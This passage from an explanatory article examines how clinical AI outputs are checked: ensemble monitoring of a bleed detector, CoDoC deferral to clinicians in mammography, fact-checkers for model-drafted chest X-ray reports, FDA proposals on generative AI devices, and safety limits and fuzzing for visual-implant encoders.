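The counts above suggest that the networks tended to make the same errors as the product. All five missed 22% of the bleeds that the product missed, but at most about 5% of those it found. These rates would be equal if the networks failed independently of the product. On scans without a bleed, all five wrongly reported a bleed in 35% of the cases where the product had made the same mistake, and in under 2% of the rest.

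Difficult scans are the most likely cause. Fang and colleagues found that the errors shared by all five networks mostly involved extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. They also annotated 281 scans in detail, and among those with a bleed, blood volume best predicted full agreement. Shared training data could also contribute. The RSNA scans are licensed only for non-commercial use, but outsiders can't tell whether the product's maker used them.

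In a second test, the researchers monitored an open-source detector that was runner-up in the RSNA contest. They retrained it on half of the RSNA scans and trained the five monitoring networks on the other half, and the results were similar. This split kept the detector and its monitors from training on the same scans, but both halves came from the same collection and were labelled the same way.

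The five networks do the same job as the product, so a hospital might ask why it shouldn't use them instead. When all five reported a bleed in the test set that the product had not reported, they were right in about 100 of 124 cases. When most of them rejected a bleed that the product had reported, the product was right in about 39 of 58. The published results don't compare the product alone, the five networks alone and a vote of all six, which a buyer would want to see.

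The product is also worth keeping because it has FDA clearance, which the five networks lack, and because the RSNA licence bars commercial use of networks trained on its scans. A monitor doesn't have to be more accurate than the product to be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Building a monitor for another task means collecting labelled scans and training a new set of networks. Fang and colleagues found that four or five networks were enough and that the benefit of more training data levelled off at about 10,000 scans. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, small networks trained on only 918 scans did best. The researchers suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to training data in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the monitor's performance differed by gender,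 age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

### How CoDoC decides when to defer

CoDoC could not check this bleed detector, because CoDoC needs a confidence score and the detector doesn't provide one. Otherwise, it needs much less than EMM. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) fit CoDoC to past cases using the product's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

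The product reports disease when its score z is above a fixed threshold. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates what would change if a clinician decided instead:

advantage(z) = λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity)

Specificity is the share of healthy people the system correctly clears. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive.

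A hypothetical set of 10,000 past mammograms includes 100 with cancer. The product reports cancer when the score is above 0.5. λ is also 0.5, so the two changes count equally.

| Score | Cancers | Healthy | Product's answer | Cancers clinicians found | Healthy women clinicians cleared | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 5 | 8,000 | No cancer | 1 | 7,600 | +1.0 | −4.0 | Accept |
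| 0.3–0.5 | 20 | 900 | No cancer | 12 | 810 | +12.0 | −0.9 | Defer |
| 0.5–0.7 | 25 | 800 | Cancer | 20 | 720 | −5.0 | +7.3 | Defer |
| 0.7–1 | 50 | 200 | Cancer | 42 | 120 | −8.0 | +1.2 | Accept |

In the second row, the product clears all 920 women and misses 20 cancers. Clinicians found 12 of those cancers, which raises sensitivity by 12 points, but wrongly recalled 90 healthy women, which lowers specificity by 0.9 points. Deferring to them is clearly better here. In the top row, clinicians would find one more cancer but recall 400 healthy women.

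Working alone, the product and the clinicians each find 75% of the cancers, while the product clears 89.9% of the healthy women and the clinicians 93.4%. The combination finds 82% and clears 96.3%, and clinicians read only 1,745 of the 10,000 mammograms. It does better because the clinicians and the product do well at different scores. An ordinary confidence threshold ignores the clinicians' record, so it would defer doubtful cases to them even where they do worse than the product.

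Real data contain too few cancers to give reliable counts in each of these bands. CoDoC therefore replaces each past case with a small bump centred on its score and adds the bumps up to get smooth curves. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this with an earlier method by Leibig and colleagues that searches directly for the best deferral thresholds. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there were plenty of past cases, but smoothing did better when there were few.

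A drawback of this simplicity is that two women with the same score get the same decision, even if one mammogram is blurred and the other is clear. EMM's networks do analyze the scan, but EMM doesn't account for how well radiologists read such scans.

### Mammography results

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. The other two tests used data from the US, where a single reader decides. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC for either sensitivity or specificity, so most rows have two results. Each result gives sensitivity and then specificity, in percent.

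| Test | Clinicians alone | Product alone | CoDoC tuned for sensitivity | CoDoC tuned for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to the first reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US screening centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| NYU Langone Health, second product | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | not reported | 96.7 / 90.9 |

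The best-known result comes from the UK system that defers to double reading and favours specificity. It matched or beat double reading on both sensitivity and specificity, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The headline reduction in false positives is 25%, though the rounded specificities in the table give about 20%.

The systems tuned for sensitivity look less attractive when their results are expressed as numbers of women. Dvijotham and colleagues counted specificity as "non-inferior" if it was statistically within five percentage points of the comparison, a generous margin for screening. Per 1,000 women, the UK system that defers to double reading and favours sensitivity would find about 0.5 more cancers than double reading does, and would wrongly recall about ten more healthy women.

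The paper also states that deferring to a single reader was more accurate than double reading, with 15% of one reader's workload. In the paper's table, that version had slightly better specificity but found fewer cancers (64.4% against 67.6%). Whether that makes it more accurate depends on how many false recalls are considered as bad as one missed cancer.

At NYU, CoDoC reduced recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 women and human readings by 53%. Only about 30 women in that test had cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The other American test is better evidence about a new site, because the product had not been trained on that centre's patients. The product's accuracy fell there, but CoDoC, tuned on local cases, still did better than both the product and the reader.

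### Tuberculosis, and two products that deferral could not improve

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. Five commercial products and a group of radiologists had each judged who needed a sputum test, and the result of that test was the reference standard. All five products outperformed the radiologists.

CoDoC raised the specificity of three products by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. It required one human reading for roughly every three or four people. It did not significantly improve the two strongest products overall.

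Dvijotham and colleagues then tested whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two products. They fitted up to ten separate deferral ranges directly to the test cases. Because the ranges were fitted to the same cases used to test them, the result is an upper limit for any method that uses only the score. It was very close to how the products performed on their own. A hospital could run the same calculation on its past cases before paying for a deferral stage, to learn whether its clinicians can correct the product's errors at any score.

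### Learned deferral since CoDoC

Researchers have continued to develop learned deferral, in which software learns from past cases who should decide. Much of this work uses simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Averaged over 14 findings, the AI alone was right in 92.0% of cases, the radiologists alone in 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help in 92.3%.

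Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave an accuracy of 92.0%, which was no improvement. Adding a third option, to defer to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. That gain is surprisingly large given that each of the three options alone scores about 92%, and the dataset has only 324 images. The software did equally well when it was given only the finding in question. It therefore seems to have learned which reader is better for each finding more than how to recognise difficult images. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader because different radiologists had read different images.

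On two larger datasets, choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist did raise accuracy, from 91.0% to 95.0% on one and from 94.0% to 95.3% on the other. But for these datasets, Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

These results are all retrospective. EMM and CoDoC both ran on stored scans, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls CoDoC's medical setting "hypothetical". *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) includes a prospective clinical study, but of a detector rather than a deferral stage. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies will have to confirm CoDoC's benefit.

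### Readers' time, and how clinicians respond to a flag

Whether deferral adds to or reduces readers' work depends on what the hospital does now. The UK system that defers to one reader adds 0.15 to 0.34 human readings per woman compared with a product working alone. The system that defers to both readers saves two-thirds of the readings compared with double reading, but only because nobody looks at most of the mammograms. A hospital that wants a person to read every mammogram would lose most of that saving.

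EMM does not by itself reduce the number of readings. If about 17% of scans showed bleeds, the average at Stanford, EMM would give red signals on roughly 4% of scans, or two or three a day at the volume in the hospital's count. About 17 of every 40 red signals would be false alarms. This adds a modest amount of work, but widening the red category to catch more of the missed bleeds would increase it quickly.

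Tired readers make more mistakes, so workload affects accuracy as well as time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds readers' fatigue into the decision to defer. CoDoC assumes that clinicians would read a deferred case exactly as they did in the past, when no software had selected it.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician worked through nine written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the second group, the software hid the predictions likely to do harm and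 displayed "the model defers to you".

The study's check was much better than any real one. It used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct.

On the conditions where the AI was wrong, clinicians working without it made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when clinicians saw the wrong prediction, and hiding the prediction recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred also left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. This effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

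One possible explanation is that clinicians took the lack of output from the AI as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference. The clinicians also worked from case descriptions rather than treating patients in person.

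Even so, the result matters for CoDoC. Its best-known UK version found 68.3% of cancers against 67.6% for double reading, and a small rise in missed cancers among deferred mammograms would cancel that gain. A screening service could put deferred mammograms on the reader's list without the message, but readers would soon learn that the software had already removed the easy ones. They might then look harder or recall more women.

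EMM's signals raise a different problem, because the radiologist still sees the product's answer. In the Stanford test, EMM gave a green signal for 117 bleeds that the product had missed. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rely more on an AI's answer when it comes with a clear statement of confidence. A green signal is meant to increase that reliance, which makes a wrong one more dangerous. A reader study could measure whether radiologists find fewer of those 117 bleeds with the green signal than without it.

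## Checking chest X-ray reports written by a model

The bleed detector that EMM monitors gives one answer per scan, so EMM can count how many other networks agree with it. Newer products draft a whole chest X-ray report using a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. The model writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely next piece given the image and the text so far.

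A report is harder to check than a label because it makes many claims, each of which can be right or wrong. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) tested two report-writing models on 208 X-rays. Reports from the better model, MedVersa, averaged about seven sentences, of which 2.5 were false. Withholding every report that contains a false sentence would probably leave few reports.

A whole report also has no equivalent of the softmax maximum. The model gives each word a probability, but a low probability may only mean that radiologists describe the same thing in several ways. A false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so readers can't spot errors from the wording.

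Suppose an X-ray shows a mildly enlarged heart, a little fluid around the right lung (a pleural effusion) and a small nodule in the same lung. A model drafts this report:

1. The heart is mildly enlarged.
2. There is a small left pleural effusion.
3. A feeding tube ends in the stomach.
4. There is no pneumothorax.

The first and last sentences are correct. (A pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make it collapse.) The report puts the effusion on the wrong side, mentions a feeding tube that does not exist, and omits the nodule.

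### Sampling more reports

RadFlag needs only the generator's output and control of its temperature, which sets how random its word choices are. The generator writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4, a general language model, then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first. This assumes that a generator will repeat findings it is confident about and vary those it has guessed.

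In the invented case, nine of the ten extra reports mention an enlarged heart and two mention a feeding tube. For MedVersa, RadFlag flags any sentence with fewer than six supporting reports, so it flags the one about the tube. Three reports put the effusion on the left and five on the right. RadFlag counts a partial match, including a different location, as support, so the effusion sentence has eight supporting reports and passes. "No pneumothorax" also passes, because RadFlag counts a report that doesn't mention a pneumothorax as support. Four of the extra reports mention the nodule, but RadFlag doesn't use this evidence because it checks only the sentences in the first report.

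The real test used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. Both generators had been trained on this collection. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds on 300 other reports, aiming to keep wrongly flagged sentences below a chosen limit. A sentence counted as false unless the radiologist's report fully supported it. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Generator | Limit | False sentences caught | True sentences flagged | False sentences before → after removing flagged ones |
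|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 5% | 28% | 6.0% | 36.6% → 30.6% |
| MedVersa | 2% | 16% | 2.1% | 36.6% → 33.1% |
| RaDialog | 5% | 24% | 8.6% | 47.5% → 43.0% |
| RaDialog | 2% | 13% | 3.4% | 47.5% → 44.9% |

Some false-alarm rates exceed the limit because the formula counts wrongly flagged sentences as a share of all sentences, not of the true ones.

The catch rates are low partly because Zhang and colleagues wanted most flags to be right, and over 70% were. RadFlag will also miss many errors in side or severity, because it counts a partial match with the wrong side or severity as support for a sentence, while the researchers grade it as an error. RadFlag did best on sentences about devices and bones. It flagged similar numbers of true and false sentences about the lungs, the heart and the space around the lungs, which are the main reason for taking a chest X-ray.

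GPT-4 also did the grading. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for both jobs may have inflated the results.

RadFlag can also withhold whole reports. When it withheld every MedVersa report with two or more flagged sentences, it removed 57 of 208. The withheld reports averaged 4.2 false sentences each, and the 151 that passed still averaged 1.9.

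### Reading the generator's internal states

In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to give each claim in a MedVersa report a risk score between 0 and 1. The network uses data from one of MedVersa's middle layers, which produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or part of a word as MedVersa writes. They trained it on MedVersa's reports on 231 MIMIC-CXR patients, using another language model, GPT-4o, to mark which claims the radiologist's report supported. They tested it on 424 examinations of 58 other patients.

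In the invented report, ReXTrust might give the feeding tube a score of 0.8, the left effusion 0.6 and the two correct sentences less than 0.2. It is more likely than RadFlag to catch that the effusion is on the wrong side, because partial matches were labeled false in its training examples. The nodule gets no score because the report doesn't mention it.

ReXTrust separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag on the same data and 0.736 for a score based on word probabilities. Its AUROC on clinically significant claims was 0.896. An AUROC isn't comparable to RadFlag's catch rate of 28%, which applies at a single threshold.

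ReXTrust's performance also varied by finding. Hardy and colleagues calculated an F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, for several common terms. The score was 0.91 for claims about pneumonia but only 0.62 for claims about pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. These figures cover only claims with risk scores in the highest or lowest quarter, where ReXTrust should be most reliable.

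Like dropout scores, this method suits manufacturers more than hospitals. A manufacturer would have to train a new checker for each generator and probably after each major update. ReXTrust may also miss the same findings as MedVersa, because if MedVersa's processing of the image has lost a faint effusion, the numbers that ReXTrust uses may contain no trace of it either.

### Comparing each phrase with the image

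A separately trained checker can use the X-ray itself. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, built one that works in three steps:

1. Software reduces each sentence to a finding in standard terms, such as "pleural effusion, present", and identifies the region of the X-ray that the sentence refers to.
2. The checker takes the finding and the X-ray, predicts whether the finding is real, and draws a box where it should be.
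3. The software compares this box with the region from the sentence.

In the invented case, the checker should accept the effusion as real but draw the box at the base of the right lung. The sentence places the effusion on the left, so the two areas don't overlap and the software reports a location error. The checker should reject the feeding tube, and it never examines the nodule.

To train the checker, Mahmood and colleagues made false findings from radiologists' reports. They reversed a finding, moved it elsewhere in the chest or replaced it with a different one, which gave them over 27 million examples. On four collections of X-rays, the checker sorted real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy. Its boxes overlapped only moderately with the correct ones, with the shared area averaging 49% to 57% of the combined area.

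The accuracy figure can mislead because it combines the catch rate with the false-alarm rate. One of the collections contains about 24,300 made-up findings and 2,200 real ones. If the test cases had the same proportions, a checker that labeled every finding as made up would be right about nine times in ten.

Mahmood and colleagues also ran the checker on reports from seven generators. They scored the errors in each report twice, once using the checker and once using the correct annotations. For the generator MAIRA-2, the average scores on one collection were 0.619 and 0.633, and over all generators and collections the agreement was 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that a manufacturer can use the checker to measure how error-prone a generator is overall. It is weaker evidence about one patient's report, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out in an average.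 Valindria's doubt about training on artificially damaged outlines also applies here, since a generator's real mistakes may be subtler than a finding moved at random.

The checker covers invented and misplaced findings but not wrong severity, and its developers leave omissions to future work. In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version to correct reports as well as check them. They claim this improved report quality by over 40%.

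### Correction that adds omissions

The most recent of these checks, *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026), corrects the report automatically. It uses a conventional classifier to decide which of 14 standard labels apply to the X-ray. A language model writes a short program that compares the report's claims with the classifier's answers, and a second language model rewrites the report without the claims that failed. This takes about nine seconds and costs less than a cent per report.

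They tested it on 4,145 X-rays from a public collection, CheXpert Plus. For the generator MedGemma, precision (the share of reported labels that were right) rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, and recall (the share of true labels that the reports contained) rose from 28.5% to 52.4%. These increases don't necessarily mean that the reports improved in every respect, because one of the 14 labels, "No Finding", makes up more than half of the true labels. The rewritten reports were normal far more often, which was usually right.

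For the twelve labels that name an abnormality, however, the correction removed about 72% of MedGemma's false findings and about 35% of its true ones, as calculated from the published rates. The next table gives approximate counts for pneumothorax, which was present in 101 of the X-rays.

| Generator | True reports of pneumothorax, before → after | False reports of pneumothorax, before → after |
|---|---|---|
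| MedGemma | 32 → 15 | 340 → 28 |
| LLaVA-Med | 30 → 6 | 1,400 → 20 |
| MAIRA-2 | 25 → 10 | 210 → 21 |

The correction removed nearly all the false alarms about collapsed lungs, but also more than half of the correct warnings. It also increased the number of reports that wrongly described an X-ray as normal. Among the 935 X-rays without the label "No Finding", about 105 had a MedGemma report with no findings before correction, and about 351 did afterward.

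Guo and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checking may remove true findings. Marking a doubtful pneumothorax would help the radiologist more than deleting it, just as flagging a heart outline would help more than silently correcting it.

Correction can occasionally restore a missing finding. In LLaVA-Med's reports, correct mentions of hazy or dense areas in the lung rose from about 8 to 83 of 578, perhaps because the classifier detected areas that the reports had described as absent. RadFlag and ReXTrust can also catch a false "no pneumothorax", because an explicit denial is a claim. None of these methods systematically searches for findings that the report doesn't mention, such as the nodule. RadFlag's extra reports or the classifier's 14 answers often contain the evidence needed for such a search. But a tool that flagged every finding missing from the draft would also produce false alarms,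 and these tests don't measure how many.

Omissions are probably common. MedVersa's reports contained 27.5% of the medical terms that an automatic tool extracted from the radiologists' reports, though part of the gap comes from differences in wording. Withholding the reports that RadFlag flagged raised this figure only to 28.6%. For RaDialog, it lowered the figure from 24.1% to 23.2%, because the withheld reports were more complete than the ones that passed.

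### A check or a better generator

Developers can also train the generator to make fewer false claims, for example by preference optimisation, which shows it better and worse versions of a report and trains it to prefer the better one. Guo and colleagues object that this often takes a lot of computing. To compare the two approaches directly, a study would have to retrain a generator, add a check to the original version and test both on the same X-rays.

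The RadFlag counts allow a rougher comparison, since both generators wrote reports for the same X-rays. Adding RadFlag to RaDialog reduced the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 43.0%. Replacing RaDialog with MedVersa, without RadFlag, reduced it to 36.6%. This discarded no sentences, and the reports contained slightly more of the radiologists' terms. Using MedVersa with RadFlag reduced it to 30.6%. So switching to the better generator helped more than adding the check, and the check still helped after the switch. But MedVersa is a different model, not a retrained RaDialog, so this doesn't show what a developer would achieve by putting the same effort into one product.

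### Two designations and one clearance

In 2026, the FDA granted breakthrough designation to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. The designation is meant to speed up development and review of promising devices. It does not mean that the FDA has cleared or approved a product for sale, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes.

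Cognita Chest X-Ray received the first designation in March. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, cites preliminary data in which it made reading X-rays 18% more efficient, which measures speed rather than errors. Aidoc announced the second designation, for First Read, in June. Hall reports that Aidoc acknowledged the problems of errors and automation bias and said that a radiologist gives final approval to every report. That review is still open to automation bias because the radiologist starts from the model's draft, and the draft helps least where it omits a finding.

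At least one device that uses a language model has clearance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc on December 23, 2025. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until June 2026 and, McGuireWoods reports, described the product as the first medical device software with language models that patients use directly. But after the FDA's August discussion paper, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless UpDoc's product was not yet on sale or MedTech Dive used a narrower definition.

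UpDoc's product does not write radiology reports, so its clearance is a limited precedent for Cognita and Aidoc. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The protocol limits the harm a badly worded answer can do, much as the queue-sorting program limits harm by only moving scans forward. A report generator has no such protocol, because its product is the text it writes.

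### What the FDA's discussion paper proposes

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, raises questions about how the agency should evaluate such products. Unlike the 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, it proposes no policy, and it does not settle whether its ideas would need new legal authority.

The FDA's discussion paper ranks risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it only gives information, at the next it directs someone to act, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second scale is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank. A draft report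 that a radiologist has to approve would probably rank fairly low on independence, but a missed pneumothorax could do severe harm. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require, or how these combinations relate to its existing device classes.

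The paper treats guardrails mostly as parts of the product. Arnold & Porter's summary of it, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lists them with the model and its instructions among the components that can change after release. Any testing would cover the finished device as hospitals will use it, not just the underlying model. A manufacturer that added RadFlag to a generator would therefore have to test the combination, and test it again if it changed the threshold.

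Two of the ten proposed areas of testing directly concern validity checks. The first is whether the device defers to a clinician when it should, with false confidence counted as a safety failure. The second is whether the device stays within its intended scope, and refusing too often also counts as a failure. Innolitics adds that the FDA would accept a language model as a grader if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert. GPT-4 would have trouble meeting that standard in the RadFlag test because it graded a check that it was part of.

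The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which may be the paper's most contested idea. The manufacturer might repeat the original tests at intervals, track changes in performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. The FDA also asks whether software could do part of this monitoring.

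### The response to the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments offering competing advice. They came from patients, care providers and manufacturers, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

Innolitics stated its position on monitoring before the deadline and said it would file a comment. It argues that a study before release measures one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Studies before release can also bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Innolitics helps manufacturers obtain clearance, so it has a commercial interest in a lighter first review, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound.

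The case for monitoring is less convincing for errors that a study could have found before release. The CheXPoT results, which come from stored X-rays, were enough to show that the correction deleted more than half of the true reports of pneumothorax. If that fault had been left for monitoring to find, it would have reached patients first. Monitoring has a clearer advantage for rare omissions, if the clinicians who review the samples read the X-ray before they see the report.

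## Checks on outputs that act directly on the body: visual implants and insulin pumps

A visual implant or an insulin pump turns its output directly into electric current or a drug dose without anyone reviewing it first, whereas a radiologist can reject a drafted report before it affects anyone. A check on such a device therefore can't wait for a clinician, and withholding the output can also harm the user. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so their blood glucose rises to dangerous levels if the pump stops for long enough. An implant that stops leaves its user without artificial vision, possibly while they are crossing a road.

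The designer therefore has to choose a safe substitute in advance, and the check has to apply it before harm becomes unavoidable. In a visual implant, the check has only a fraction of a second before the next pulse. The insulin systems described below choose a dose every five minutes, which leaves plenty of time for computation, but the check still has to act early because insulin works for hours and a pump can't remove it.

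### Four limits on a visual implant

A visual implant turns camera images into electrical pulses on the retina or in the visual part of the brain, and the user sees the pulses as spots of light. In newer designs, a neural network called an encoder chooses the pulses. The encoder is a perception model only in a loose sense, because its output instructs the electrodes rather than describing the patient. But this output is easier to check than a diagnosis, because simple arithmetic can test whether the pulses are within safety limits.

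*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses four limits. For each electrode i, the encoder sets a frequency f in pulses per second, a duration p in milliseconds and an amplitude a in microamperes (µA). Each pulse has two phases of opposite direction, and in the formulas each phase lasts p.

- Timing: 2pᵢ ≤ 1000/fᵢ, because both phases have to fit into one cycle.
- Charge: pᵢaᵢ ≤ ε₁, because too much charge can damage the electrode or the tissue around it.
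- Total current: Σaᵢ ≤ ε₂, added up over all electrodes.
- Active electrodes: the number with aᵢ > 0 must not exceed ε₃.

| Limit | Retina | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per electrode (ε₁) | 628 nanocoulombs | 20.4 nanocoulombs |
| Total current (ε₂) | 6,000 µA | 3,600 µA |
| Active electrodes (ε₃) | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

Suppose an encoder gives one retinal electrode 50 pulses per second, with an amplitude of 200 µA and a duration of 4 milliseconds per phase. Each cycle lasts 1000/50 = 20 milliseconds and the pulse's two phases take 8 milliseconds, so the pulse fits. Its charge per phase is 4 × 200 = 800 nanocoulombs, which is 27% over the limit. If the encoder raises the frequency to 150 pulses per second, the cycle shrinks to 6.7 milliseconds and the pulse no longer fits. If 40 electrodes each deliver 200 µA at once, the total is 8,000 µA, which is too high even if the charge on each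 electrode is acceptable.

### Searching for images that break the limits

Testing an encoder on a collection of typical images may miss the rare ones that produce unsafe pulses. Fuzzing, a method from software testing, searches for failures by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. Downing and colleagues used a version called coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeats three steps:

1. The software picks an image from a small starting set and makes ten altered copies, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening it.
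2. The encoder turns each copy into pulses, and the software records any that break a limit.
3. If a copy produces a kind of output that no earlier image produced, the software adds it to the starting set.

The third step needs a definition of "a kind of output". One of the two best definitions in the study uses the ratio of each quantity to its limit, which is 800/628 = 1.27 for the charge in the example. The software sorts these ratios into bins, with a separate set for each limit, and for each electrode if the limit applies to single electrodes. Coverage is the share of bins that at least one image has reached. If the bins are 0.1 wide, the first image to bring this electrode's charge to between 1.2 and 1.3 times the limit increases coverage, so the software keeps the image and alters it further.

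A search that ignores coverage can get stuck. A simpler strategy, which made small changes to the image with the most violations, found far more violations than the others, but they were nearly all alike. Searches guided by the two best definitions of coverage found more varied violations than random images or older methods that count which of the network's artificial neurons an image activates. These searches don't need access to the inside of the encoder, so an outside laboratory could use them to test a manufacturer's product.

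### Which encoders broke the limits

Downing and colleagues tested six retinal encoders and three for the brain, all in simulation. The original retinal encoder was by far the worst, and the search found more than 500,000 violations of the timing and charge limits. Its developers had trained it to reproduce images, with no penalty for unsafe pulses.

The other five retinal encoders share a newer design and were trained on more data. The table compares four of them with the fifth, the baseline. The validation loss measures how much the simulated percept differs from the target image, so lower is better.

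| Retinal encoder | Validation loss | Violations compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0625 | |
| Penalty on pulse duration | 0.0703 | Fewer in total, but more of total current |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer in total |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer in total, but more of charge |
| Frequency clipped at a maximum | 0.0628 | Largest drop in timing violations |

The frequency penalty improved both safety and the simulated vision, so safer training did not always make the vision worse. But a penalty aimed at one limit could increase violations of another, and this did not show up in the validation loss.

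The encoders for the brain use a fixed frequency and duration, so their pulses always fit into the cycle, but they broke the charge and active-electrode limits more often than the retinal encoders did. Two variants activated too many electrodes less often than the basic version. One was penalised during training for activating neighbouring electrodes together, and the other was trained to account for neighbouring electrodes strengthening each other's effect. Both still produced violations, and their validation losses were higher (0.083 and 0.088, against 0.074 for the basic version). The paper is inconsistent about the second variant. According to the results, it had fewer violations, but according to the discussion, encoders of this type tended to produce stronger unsafe currents. Both could be true if the variant used fewer electrodes but drove them harder.

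These counts don't measure how often a user would receive an unsafe instruction in daily life. The search deliberately looks for violations, and half of its starting sets came from a general photo collection that the encoders weren't trained on. One image can also break the timing and charge limits on many electrodes. If the 500,000 figure counts each electrode separately, a single image could contribute up to 450.

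### What a limiter does to the picture

Fuzzing is done before release, so it can't stop an unsafe pulse in a working implant. Current devices rely on firmware or hardware that clips, rescales or drops unsafe pulses. Such a limiter is a validity check that corrects the output instead of withholding it.

In the example with 50 pulses per second, a limiter could keep the 4-millisecond duration and lower the amplitude from 200 to 157 µA, which reduces the charge to 628 nanocoulombs. At 150 pulses per second, it would first have to shorten each phase to 3.3 milliseconds. The charge would still be 667 nanocoulombs, so the limiter would also lower the amplitude to 188 µA. If 40 electrodes together draw 8,000 µA, the limiter can multiply every amplitude by 0.75. If more than 100 electrodes are active, it has to switch some off.

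A correctly built limiter enforces all four limits for every possible image, including images not tested during fuzzing. No training method in the study achieved that. But like the corrected heart outlines, the corrected pulses only satisfy the coded rules, so they may still show the user the wrong scene.

Each kind of correction would affect vision differently, because the brightness and size of a spot of light depend on amplitude and frequency. Clipping removes contrast. With 4-millisecond pulses, electrodes meant to receive 160, 200 and 300 µA all get 157 µA, and the user can no longer tell a bright area from a brighter one. Rescaling keeps the proportions but dims the whole picture, so the faintest spots may disappear, while switching electrodes off leaves gaps in the picture.

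Downing and colleagues did not measure these effects in users. The closest evidence is that the encoder with clipped frequencies had almost the same validation loss as the baseline (0.0628 against 0.0625). This suggests that clipping frequency has little effect on performance, at least in simulation, but it doesn't cover clipped amplitudes or missing electrodes.

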